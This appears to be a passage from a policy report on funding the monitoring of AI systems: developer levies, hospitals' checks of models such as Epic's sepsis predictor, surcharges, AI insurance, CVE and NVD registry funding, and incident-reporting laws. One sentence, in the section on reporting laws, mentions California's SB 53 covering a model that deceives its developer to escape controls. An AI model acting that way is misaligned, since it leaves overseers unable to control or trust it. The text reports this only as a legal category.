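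Targets need as much care as spending rules. It is easier to check whether the FDA met a deadline than to count the injuries it prevented, so staff who are short of time tend to put speed first. Adding a safety target helps only if staff can't meet it by doing worse work. If an AI monitor had to close 90% of its investigations within 30 days, it might close difficult ones without an answer to meet the deadline. A target for how soon it must start investigating would be safer, and so would a published list of unresolved cases.

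How much harm comes from depending on the payer is harder to judge. The deadline studies don't isolate that harm, because a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have rushed the same decisions. The clearer problem is that companies helped choose those deadlines and could negotiate while the agency's income was about to expire. A permanent levy would avoid much of this problem if the legislature set the targets after hearing from the public as well as developers.

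### Where drugs differ from AI

A drug company cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, so it benefits from a fee that speeds up the review. If a drug will bring in $1 million a day in sales, approval three months sooner is worth about $90 million. Most AI developers need no approval before they release a model, and an office that investigates their failures offers them no comparable benefit. They are therefore likely to resist a levy more than drug companies resisted the fees, though they would also have less reason to press the monitor to hurry.

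Drugs also change much less often than AI models. A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same substance as one sold in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of records. Evidence about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. Frequent changes also make it harder to set fees. If an AI levy copied Europe's units and charged for each version, a developer that released a separately named version every month would pay twelve times as much as one that released the same changes under a single name.

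The researchers who studied Vioxx could also use prescriptions and hospital records to identify the patients who took it, then compare heart attacks among people taking different painkillers. Most AI systems leave no such records. A person whose loan application fails may not know that an AI system screened it, and no register lists everyone who followed a chatbot's medical advice. The twelve hospitals' records do name every child and every dose, but an investigator could use them to find the faulty update only if the hospitals had also noted which version of the assistant suggested each dose.

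## Charging the organisations and people who use AI

The twelve hospitals hold the records that would expose the dosing error, which is a practical reason to make the users of AI pay for monitoring. Users can pay in three ways.

| Route | Who hands over the money | What monitoring results | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own checks | Each deployer, from its operating budget | Tests on its own cases | Its own managers |
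| Surcharge | Customers, through the seller's bill | Whatever the recipient of the money chooses to do | The seller, or everyone if a public monitor gets the money and publishes |
| Insurance | Deployers or developers, through their premiums | Inspections that the insurer expects to reduce claims | The insurer and usually the policyholder |

### Should those who benefit pay?

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, whoever gains from something should pay its costs. A hospital that saves staff time with an AI assistant, for example, would spend some of the savings on checking the assistant.

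But the organisation that uses AI doesn't always get the benefit. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which reports on a workshop of US health and technology leaders, notes that health systems pay the upfront costs, while the returns are delayed, uncertain and often shared with others who paid nothing. If an AI tool keeps patients' blood pressure under control, their insurer saves money, but a hospital that charges for each visit may lose income.

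The people who benefit from AI may also differ from those who benefit from monitoring it. A loan applicant rejected by a faulty system has more to gain from monitoring than the bank does, but it would be unreasonable to charge the applicant for it.

### Which hospitals check their models

Many hospitals use models that estimate things like a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment. Their experience is good evidence of what happens when deployers have to pay for their own checks.

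Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias, such as more frequent errors for one racial group. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models.

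*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the next year's survey for the US health department. The table shows the share of AI-using hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Checks after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Member of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
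| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

In a year, the share of hospitals testing their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Including hospitals that checked only a few of their models raises the overall figures to 82%, 74% and 79%.

These numbers may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and 21% of those using AI did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals may also have overstated their checking in the 2023 data because algorithmic bias was a topical concern.

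Lack of money is a plausible explanation for the gap, though the surveys don't prove it. A system with twenty hospitals can test a model once for $100,000, or $5,000 per hospital, while an independent hospital has to pay the full amount itself. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 39% of US hospitals lost money on their operations in 2023. *Hospitals see financial gains, but the clouds are forming* (Southwick, 2026) gives a median operating margin of 1.5% for non-profit hospitals in fiscal 2025. At that margin, a hospital with $100 million in revenue has $1.5 million left over, and a $100,000 test would use up a fifteenth of it.

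Expertise also affects how much hospitals test their models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong's team thought that hospitals that build models test more because building and testing need similar skills. Nong told McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models, whose designers may have had very different patients in mind. The need for testing may therefore be greatest at the hospitals that do the least of it.

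### What hospitals found in Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large seller of hospital records software, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 27,700 patients at their own hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

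The results varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this version, so at worst the model did no better than chance and at best it matched Epic's figures. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on about 227,000 stays in four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. The new version still produced many false alarms, and its performance differed so much between institutions that the researchers advised each hospital to run its own test.

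The Epic case is the best argument for having deployers check the systems they use, because a central test at one hospital would have misled many others. But other hospitals learned of Michigan's result only because academics published it. A small hospital that got the same result might have switched off the alerts without telling anyone.

A small hospital also learns less from the same effort. If a sepsis model catches 60% of cases, a hospital with 1,000 sepsis cases a year could measure that rate to within about three percentage points. A hospital with 40 cases could conclude only that the rate was probably between 45% and 75%, which might not be enough to tell a good model from a poor one.

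Much of the work is the same at every hospital. If a test costs $100,000, perhaps $60,000 goes on writing the software and deciding what counts as sepsis, and $40,000 on examining local records. A hundred hospitals working separately would spend $10 million. If one team wrote the software and defined sepsis for all of them, the total would be $4.06 million, and each hospital would still get a local result.

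### Who pays the hospital back

Reliable figures for the cost of monitoring clinical AI are hard to find. In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asks whether AI is viable if it raises the cost of care by 20%, a hypothetical figure that would cover much more than monitoring. Another researcher quoted in the article says many institutions do not routinely monitor how their algorithms perform.

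Some payers reimburse hospitals for using AI. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has offered temporary extra payments for certain new tools. AIMed's *Cracking the code on AI reimbursement in healthcare* cites payments of up to $1,040 for software that detects strokes and about $1,025 for software that detects heart failure. But these payments are for using the tool, so a hospital can receive the same amount whether or not it checks that the tool works.

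According to PHTI, it is not yet settled how clinicians should bill for overseeing AI. Insurers could adapt the existing billing codes for supervision, but those would pay a doctor to review one patient's recommendation at a time and would pay nobody to compare a year of doses across twelve hospitals. The workshop's participants preferred to tie payment to results, as Medicare's new ten-year ACCESS programme does. A clinic paid for lowering blood pressure has a reason to measure it, but not to look for a rare fault that hardly changes the average.

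### A surcharge on each user or use

A surcharge would add a small amount to the price of each user account, or "seat", or to each unit of use. If the seller keeps the money, the surcharge is just a price rise, and customers can't tell whether it paid for any monitoring. A surcharge that goes to a public monitor serves the same purpose as a levy on developers.

In the earlier example, four developers fund a $20 million office. If they have 50 million paying users between them, directly or through other companies' products, a surcharge of 40 cents a year per user would raise the same amount. As with a levy, how sellers and customers share the real cost would depend on the market, regardless of who sends in the money.

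The surcharge would be more expensive to collect than a direct charge on the four developers. Suppose 5,000 companies sell products built on the developers' models, and each spends $1,000 a year counting its users and filing a return. The total would be $5 million, a quarter of the money raised. Billing the developers directly might cost them $5,000 each, or $20,000 in all. The rules for the surcharge would also have to prevent double charging, since the company that makes the prescribing assistant buys access from a developer and sells seats to hospitals.

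Choosing the unit to charge for is also difficult. A charge per seat is the same for a doctor who uses the assistant once a week as for one who uses it all day, and an autonomous agent has no seat to charge for. A charge per token follows use more closely, but it makes precautions more expensive. A hospital that has a second model check every dose may process twice as many tokens and pay twice the surcharge.

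No paying customer would notice a surcharge of 40 cents a year. But if the monitor had the $400 million budget from the earlier example, the surcharge would be $8 a year. That is 0.3% of the annual price of a $200-a-month subscription, 3% of a $20 one and 17% of a $4 one, so a flat charge would fall hardest on people who can afford only the cheapest plan. Setting the surcharge as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

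Free services are a harder problem because there is no bill to add the charge to. Suppose the four developers also have 500 million free users. Dividing the $20 million among all 550 million people would reduce the charge to 3.6 cents each, but collecting that amount would cost more than it raised. Exempting free users would make paying customers cover the cost of monitoring everyone else. Charging the developers for their free users would effectively be a levy on the companies, raising about $18 million of the $20 million directly from them.

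A levy on developers is therefore the better way to fund a general monitor. A surcharge makes more sense within one industry, where it could pay for checks at organisations that can't afford them. If 3,000 hospitals paid an average of $2,000 a year, in proportion to their revenue, they would raise $6 million, enough for sixty tests at $100,000 each. Poorer hospitals could get these tests free if they published the results. This would keep the local knowledge, remove some duplication, and give independent hospitals with fewer resources some of the support that Nong's team concluded they need.

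### Insurance premiums that pay for inspection

An insurer that covers AI failures has to pay for them, so it has a financial reason to inspect its customers' systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers therefore have a better incentive than ordinary auditors, who lose little if they miss a fault. The lead author works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but the argument has a precedent. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable.

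Insurers moved in two directions in 2025 and 2026. Some began to sell AI cover, while others removed AI from their ordinary policies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, mapped 26 products and exclusions, including these:

| Company | What it offers or excludes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backs AI sellers' guarantees of performance, mainly against drift | Since 2018 |
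| Armilla | Covers liability for AI errors, up to $25 million | From April 2025, limit raised in January 2026 |
| AIUC | Covers liability for AI agents, up to $50 million, and links the cover to an audit | From July 2025 |
| Coalition | Helps customers respond to deepfakes | From December 2025 |
| Verisk | Supplies standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies | From January 2026 |
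| W. R. Berkley | Excludes almost any use or development of AI from several kinds of policy | Filed in late 2025 |

These are advertised positions, not records of paid claims. The law firm Fenwick says that insurers who clarify their policies exclude AI more often than they cover it. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 one of the people who wrote Verisk's exclusions did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

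Insurance pays for little monitoring when policies exclude AI or are vague about it. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that didn't mention AI. An insurer that covers AI by accident is unlikely to inspect it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

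Insurance that specifically covers AI can be closely tied to monitoring. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, wants to watch every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Even a diligent insurer looks only for harm that leads to claims. Suppose a $2,000 inspection halves a hospital's 1% chance of an accident that does $1 million of harm, preventing $5,000 of harm on average. If patients would recover the full amount, the insurer saves $5,000 and pays for the inspection. If they would recover only a fifth, because most never learn that an AI system was involved, the insurer saves $1,000 and doesn't inspect. The insurer would also not look for harms too diffuse for anyone to sue over.

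The available insurance cover doesn't match the public record of harm either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered drift, the gradual worsening of a model's performance, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent kind. The mismatch may be due as much to gaps in the records as to insurers' choices, since drift rarely makes the news.

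Insurers could learn a lot by pooling their claims. Anaesthesia in the US became safer partly because the Closed Claims Project collected insurers' malpractice claims and used them to develop safety measures. But insurers have usually kept data on new risks to themselves, hoping to set better prices than their rivals. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, and it gives its analysis to members. This makes the findings a club good, and a hospital whose insurer isn't a member may never hear of them.

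### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects ten claims a year, totalling $10 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than twenty claims is under 0.2%, so a reserve of another $10 million is nearly always enough. If investors want a 5% return for providing that reserve, each hospital's premium comes to $10,500, before the insurer's running costs.

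Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but claims are zero in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. The insurer needs about $990 million in reserve, which costs nearly $50 million a year, and the premium rises to about $60,000. Few hospitals would pay six times as much for protection against the same average loss.

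The insurer doesn't know that the chance is 1%, either. Five years without a failure would be 95% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, and still 59% likely if it were 10%. Waiting for more data doesn't help much when developers replace their models every few months. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that there is no history of settled claims for AI agents yet. It also finds, using records of coding agents at work, that better information makes premiums more accurate but reduces large losses only if someone uses it to prevent failures.

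The example is extreme, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses when such a failure affects many customers. They expect insurers to limit or exclude coverage for these events before any government backstop is in place. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of the underlying model.

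That exclusion would apply to the dosing error if the developer's update caused it. The hospitals' insurer would then have little reason to look for the fault in advance. It would investigate only after an injured child's family made a claim, and mainly to show that the fault lay with the developer's model. The insurer might be the first to find the cause, and could keep that finding in a confidential claims file.

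## Shared registries of software flaws and AI incidents

A shared registry would let every hospital look up the cause of the dosing error, which might otherwise stay in an insurer's files. Computer security has had such a registry since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. It gives each publicly known flaw in software or hardware its own number, and companies and governments around the world rely on those numbers. AI has incident databases, but none is as widely used in organisations' daily work.

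### What a registry adds

When a software flaw has no common name, two people can discuss it without realising they mean the same one. A security tool and Microsoft's update notes might describe the same fault in Windows file sharing differently. If both use the number CVE-2017-0144, a hospital can match the tool's warning to the update that fixes the fault.

If every record states the affected product and versions in the same format, a program can match the records against everything installed on 10,000 computers.

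A shared registry also gives organisations one place to look for warnings. If 500 software suppliers publish warnings and 10,000 organisations each follow every supplier's website, there are five million connections to maintain. With a registry, each supplier and each organisation needs only one connection, for a total of 10,500. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that losing CVE would be like "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once", according to eSecurity Planet.

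A common name is an unusual public good, because excluding people makes it less useful to the remaining users. If only paying members could use CVE numbers, a member's suppliers and contractors might not know the numbers, and the member would need a second set of names to discuss flaws with everyone else. A registry can charge for extra analysis or a faster feed, but it more or less has to provide the numbers for free.

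### The life of a CVE entry

Many parties handle a registry entry between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, and no single budget covers all their work.

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting the flaw | Researchers, security companies and software makers | Their employers or the researchers themselves, though some software makers pay rewards |
| Assigning a number and writing the record | A CVE Numbering Authority | The authority, from its own budget |
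| Running the programme and publishing the list | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | CISA |
| Adding the severity, type of flaw and affected products | Contractors at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs | NIST, with help from CISA until fiscal 2023 |
| Repeating some of that analysis and adding advice on urgency | CISA's Vulnrichment programme | CISA |
| Searching computers for the flaw | Security companies' tools | The companies' customers |
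| Installing the fix | The hospital or other user | The user |

Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports more than 530 numbering authorities, including software makers, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies. Each covers its own area of responsibility, so a software maker may write the records of flaws in its own products.

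The NVD copies each new record automatically within about an hour. Its analysts then add the details that security tools need, a process called enrichment. In the 30 days before 7 April 2026, about 300,000 users downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day from the database, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

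This arrangement keeps public spending low, because hundreds of organisations number flaws at their own expense. But it gives them little reason to write good records. A software maker pays to fill in every field, while users checking whether the flaw affects them get most of the benefit. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the product. A tool can't match such a record to a computer until somebody works out which product it describes.

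### The funding crisis of April 2025

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government has always been CVE's only funder. The institute calls the programme a global public good and wants other countries, which now use it free, to help pay for it. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, has traditionally funded CVE one year at a time, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025).

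On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it to 16 March 2026. That sum is for the whole contract, not a single year, and MITRE's work also included a companion catalogue of weakness types. Earlier that month, MITRE had said it would lay off 442 people after the government cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts.

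CISA exercised the option late that night, hours before the deadline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. The extension lasted 11 months. A CISA official later blamed the delay on a broad review of the agency's contracts and said operations had continued without disruption.

The programme kept issuing CVE numbers, but people who depended on them had already begun preparing to do without it. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them. A Luxembourg researcher and a Google engineer introduced a decentralised numbering system called GCVE. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own database, although it uses CVE numbers and ENISA says it doesn't compete with the programme. These are all sensible precautions, but if several of these groups started issuing their own numbers for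 the same flaws, users would lose the common names that made the registry useful.

### The CVE Foundation and mixed funding

On 16 April, some members of CVE's board announced a different plan, in which a non-profit called the CVE Foundation would take over the programme. They had spent a year preparing it. They had long worried about a resource used worldwide being tied to one government, because the money might stop and other countries might doubt the programme's neutrality. The foundation aimed to make the programme less reliant on a single source of funding.

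Splitting a registry's cost among several funders makes it less likely to lose all its money but more likely to lose some. Suppose three funders each pay a third of the cost, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all the money is one in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for a single funder. But the chance that at least one withdraws rises to about 14%, so the registry would lose part of its funding roughly every seven years and would spend more time on fundraising. The decisions may not be independent, since a recession could hit all three funders.

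CISA argued against handing the programme to private organisations, saying they have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. This is a fair worry about a body funded by software makers, who may prefer fewer or vaguer records of their own flaws. It is less persuasive against a non-profit with several governments among its funders. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025) reports that by September 2025 CISA was itself evaluating ways to diversify the programme's funding.

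Pressure to find CVE a new owner has since eased. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported on 9 March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to the report's sources, CVE used to compete with other projects for CISA's leftover funds, but now has a protected line in the agency's budget. Minutes of a 21 January board meeting include a promise of "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the foundation, called the change huge and suggested there was less need to take the programme away from the government.

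The new arrangement is hard to check. The funding amount is secret even from the board, MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a freedom-of-information request has gone unanswered. A protected budget line is also only a limited safeguard, because Congress still has to fund CISA. Tod Beardsley, another board member and a former CISA official, wrote for runZero (2026) in the summer that taxpayers still fund CVE from year to year.

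### The proposal in Congress

Two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to write the CVE programme into law in 2026 through an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their proposal would let the programme keep money granted by Congress until it was spent, instead of losing it at the end of the fiscal year, though Congress would still have to grant the money. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from foreign governments, which would make mixed funding legally possible.

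The amendment would have given the government more control in return. CISA now sponsors the programme and MITRE operates it, with advice from a board of 21 members and three liaisons. The amendment would have put CISA in charge and created a board of 15, most of whose rotating members would have come from companies, universities, researchers and foreign governments. CISA's director would have appointed these members, but could have removed them only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would also have had to write a ten-year modernisation plan.

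Beardsley liked much of this, partly because the present board can't make MITRE update the website or demand better records. He noted that CISA already has great influence, since it pays for everything and has three of the 24 seats. He worried most that an openly American programme would encourage other countries to start their own numbering systems. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helped oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but warned that overly precise rules would make the programme hard to adapt.

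The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment for debate, so the full House never voted on it.

### More flaws and a search for better records

AI has made the funding question more urgent by making flaws easier to find. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year. CISA has announced a pilot in which selected AI companies can assign CVE numbers to the flaws they find with their own models.

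On 23 September CISA published a plan for what it calls a "Quality Era", covering the programme's governance, participation, infrastructure and records. Experts who spoke to Starks supported the aims but doubted some of the details. Alrich said the plan would not fix the missing product identifiers. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but didn't publish them.

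That autumn CISA also moved to VINCE-NT, a new platform for coordinating reports of flaws (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). It had told federal agencies to set priorities by actual risk, and it set 28 September as the end date for its weekly bulletin of new flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). In October Cerkovnik was preparing to leave after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*), and even a programme with secure funding can still lose experienced staff.

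### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD's crisis came more than a year before CVE's and did much more damage. In February 2024, NIST let the contract for the NVD's analysts lapse. MITRE and the numbering authorities kept publishing records, and the NVD kept copying them, but enrichment almost stopped.

One cause was a loss of funding. CISA had given the NVD nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew the payment the next year. The NIST manager responsible for the database was unwilling to ask for more money because other projects were competing for the same funds. NIST's leaders transferred money for a new contract only after enrichment had been stopped for over a month.

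Poor planning was the other cause. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not bid again, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was reserved for small businesses. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspector general's staff calculated that meeting the deadline would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but a full team of trained analysts could have processed only about 5,300. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

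The delay also affected flaws that attackers were already using. CISA keeps a catalogue of these flaws, and federal agencies had two weeks to fix each one. Inspectors thought the NVD should enrich them within one working day. Between February 2024 and December 2025, the NVD missed that standard for 34% of the 226 flaws they checked.

Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But NIST (2026) gave up trying to analyse every entry because submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to entries that meet certain criteria, such as flaws in critical software. It moved older entries in the backlog to a category called "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying the team's ability to keep up was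 "just not there". If 96,000 new entries arrive in 2026 and analysts repeat their record pace, they will enrich about 44% of them.

### Why paying for a database does not pay for analysis

Listing a flaw costs much less than analyzing it. Expanding a database from 50,000 records to 100,000 takes little extra work, but a person has to spend time analyzing each entry. If CISA's $3.8 million was half of the NVD's funding, the total was about $7.6 million. A budget of that size spread over 42,000 entries comes to about $180 each, including the cost of running the database. At that rate, covering the 54,000 entries that analysts might not reach in 2026 would cost nearly $10 million more.

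Some of the analysis was wasteful. CISA started Vulnrichment in May 2024, when the NVD was struggling, but CISA and NIST didn't coordinate, even though they used the same contractor. By the end of 2025 they had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, which cost NIST about $200,000. Inspectors also estimated that NIST could free up $800,000 over two years if it stopped scoring the severity of flaws that others had already scored.

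NIST agreed to all the recommendations, but its lawyers called the inspectors' report incomplete. They said the law requires NIST to score flaws in open-source software, and that CISA had duplicated NIST's work rather than the reverse. NIST had also argued that companies may give biased scores to flaws in their own products, but it gave the inspectors no evidence of this. Scoring also depends on judgement. When pairs of the inspectors' specialists independently scored the same 69 flaws, they agreed on only eight.

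Better coordination would help, but it can't save enough to close the gap. Analysts spend most of their time on the harder work of identifying the affected products. CISA stopped doing this in December 2024, partly because it was so slow, which left NIST as the only government source of this information.

AI may eventually make this work cheaper. In August 2026 NIST asked for advice on using AI to modernise the NVD (Edwards 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). The US government has also started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software flaws. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

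### Who runs the AI incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database with grants and with help from partner organisations and volunteers. Editors check submissions, which are usually links to news articles, and group reports of the same event under one incident number, so the database has the beginnings of a common naming system.

Member governments fund the OECD, which runs its AI incident monitor with its own staff and partners. Software groups news articles about the same event and sorts them by type of harm. This makes the monitor cheaper to expand than a database with human editors, but the software can misread an article or count one event twice.

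Because both incident databases depend on news coverage, entries can fall when newspapers lose interest in chatbot errors, even if the errors continue. CVE avoids much of this problem because software makers and researchers submit flaws themselves, before any harm has happened. AI developers have no comparable role in either database.

CVE has one entry for each flaw, however often attackers use it, whereas an incident database has one for each harmful event. If the prescribing assistant injured children in three of the twelve hospitals, the AI Incident Database might have three entries and no record of the fault that connected them. A better registry would give the fault its own number and link every injury and near miss to it, so that the twelve pharmacists' short reports would be collected in one place.

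Such a fault would be harder to confirm than an ordinary software flaw, which a researcher can usually prove exists by triggering it again. The assistant confuses pounds with kilograms about once a month in each hospital, so a developer could test thousands of prescriptions without seeing the error. By the time the developer saw it, they might have replaced the version that caused it.

### Registries of models

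A fault report is most useful when it identifies the exact system, but AI systems have the same naming problem that takes up so much of the NVD analysts' time. "The prescribing assistant" could mean a product, one of its updates or the underlying model. A registry of models would give each released version a number, and each product would list the versions it used. A hospital could then record the version number with every suggested dose, and an investigator could sort the errors by version.

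The registries governments have created so far are not designed for this. New York's public list names the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The EU's AI Act provides for a database in which providers register many kinds of high-risk system. Neither is meant to let a hospital look up which version of a model produced a particular dose on a given day.

Developers could supply version numbers very cheaply, since they already keep them for their own engineers. Most of the cost would come from keeping the product lists up to date, and it would fall on thousands of small software companies. As with CVE, each company would pay for a careful record that mainly helps others. A buyer as large as a national health service could solve part of this problem by refusing to buy products without such a record.

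### What the reporting laws collect

Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents. These laws could provide the direct reports that the public databases lack.

| Law | Who reports | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
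| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from the office |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | The authority in the country where the incident happened | Article 73 doesn't require publication |

Illinois's SB 315 will add another set of state reports when it takes effect in 2027.

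The deadlines are shorter in emergencies. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 allows ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but like the EU's monitoring duty, it does not apply until December 2027.

California's law covers only a few kinds of event, including injuries that result from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The broader European definition also includes serious harm to people's health and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, but neither definition would cover the twelve hospitals' near misses.

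SB 53 also lets the public report incidents, but it exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. A hospital in Ohio therefore can't use a report filed in California to protect its patients, and outside researchers can't link the report to an entry in the AI Incident Database. A registry could publish the type of fault, the affected version and the remedy while keeping the customer's name and any dangerous details secret. CVE works roughly this way, since its entries describe flaws and need not name who was affected.

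The offices that receive these reports have no guaranteed budget for studying them. California doesn't charge developers for the work, so its Office of Emergency Services has to fund it from the state budget, alongside its work on fires and earthquakes. New York can recover its costs through the levy, but its Act sets no budget. The EU's AI Act requires member countries to give their authorities adequate resources but doesn't provide the money.

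There may be few reports at first because the thresholds are so high, but each could take far longer to understand than an ordinary software flaw. If an analyst who costs $100 an hour spent two weeks on each report, each would cost $8,000, or about 44 times the rough figure for an NVD entry. Ten reports a year would cost $80,000, which a state can easily afford. If a legislature lowered the threshold to include near misses and received 5,000 reports, the same level of analysis would cost $40 million. It would then need to choose which reports deserve attention, as NIST did in 2026, preferably before a backlog forced it to.

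### Three ways to fund a registry

A registry can depend on a single government sponsor, its members' dues or philanthropy. Each source of funding can work for a while, but becomes harder to sustain as the registry grows.

Suppose a registry has fixed costs of $1 million a year and spends $200 analysing each entry. With 10,000 entries a year, it needs $3 million. If AI tools or new laws triple the number of entries, it needs $7 million.

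If a government keeps its grant at $3 million, it will pay to analyze only a third of the entries. The database will look healthy because the list keeps growing, but the funding shortage will leave a backlog of entries awaiting analysis.

If 600 members have been paying $5,000 each, their dues have to rise to about $11,700. If 200 leave over the increase, the other 400 will have to pay $17,500 each, which may drive out more. The $9 million a donor promised for three years will last about 15 months.

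**A single government sponsor** can still provide the best basic registry, because it can give the results to everyone and doesn't need to recruit members. CVE has run this way for more than 26 years. However, a decision by one office can end the service. The NVD's loss of half its money shows that a second public funder gives little protection if it can withdraw without notice. The sponsor can also keep the terms secret, and foreign users may not trust it. Some European stakeholders have reportedly discussed changing EU law to refer to a number managed by ENISA instead of a CVE number.

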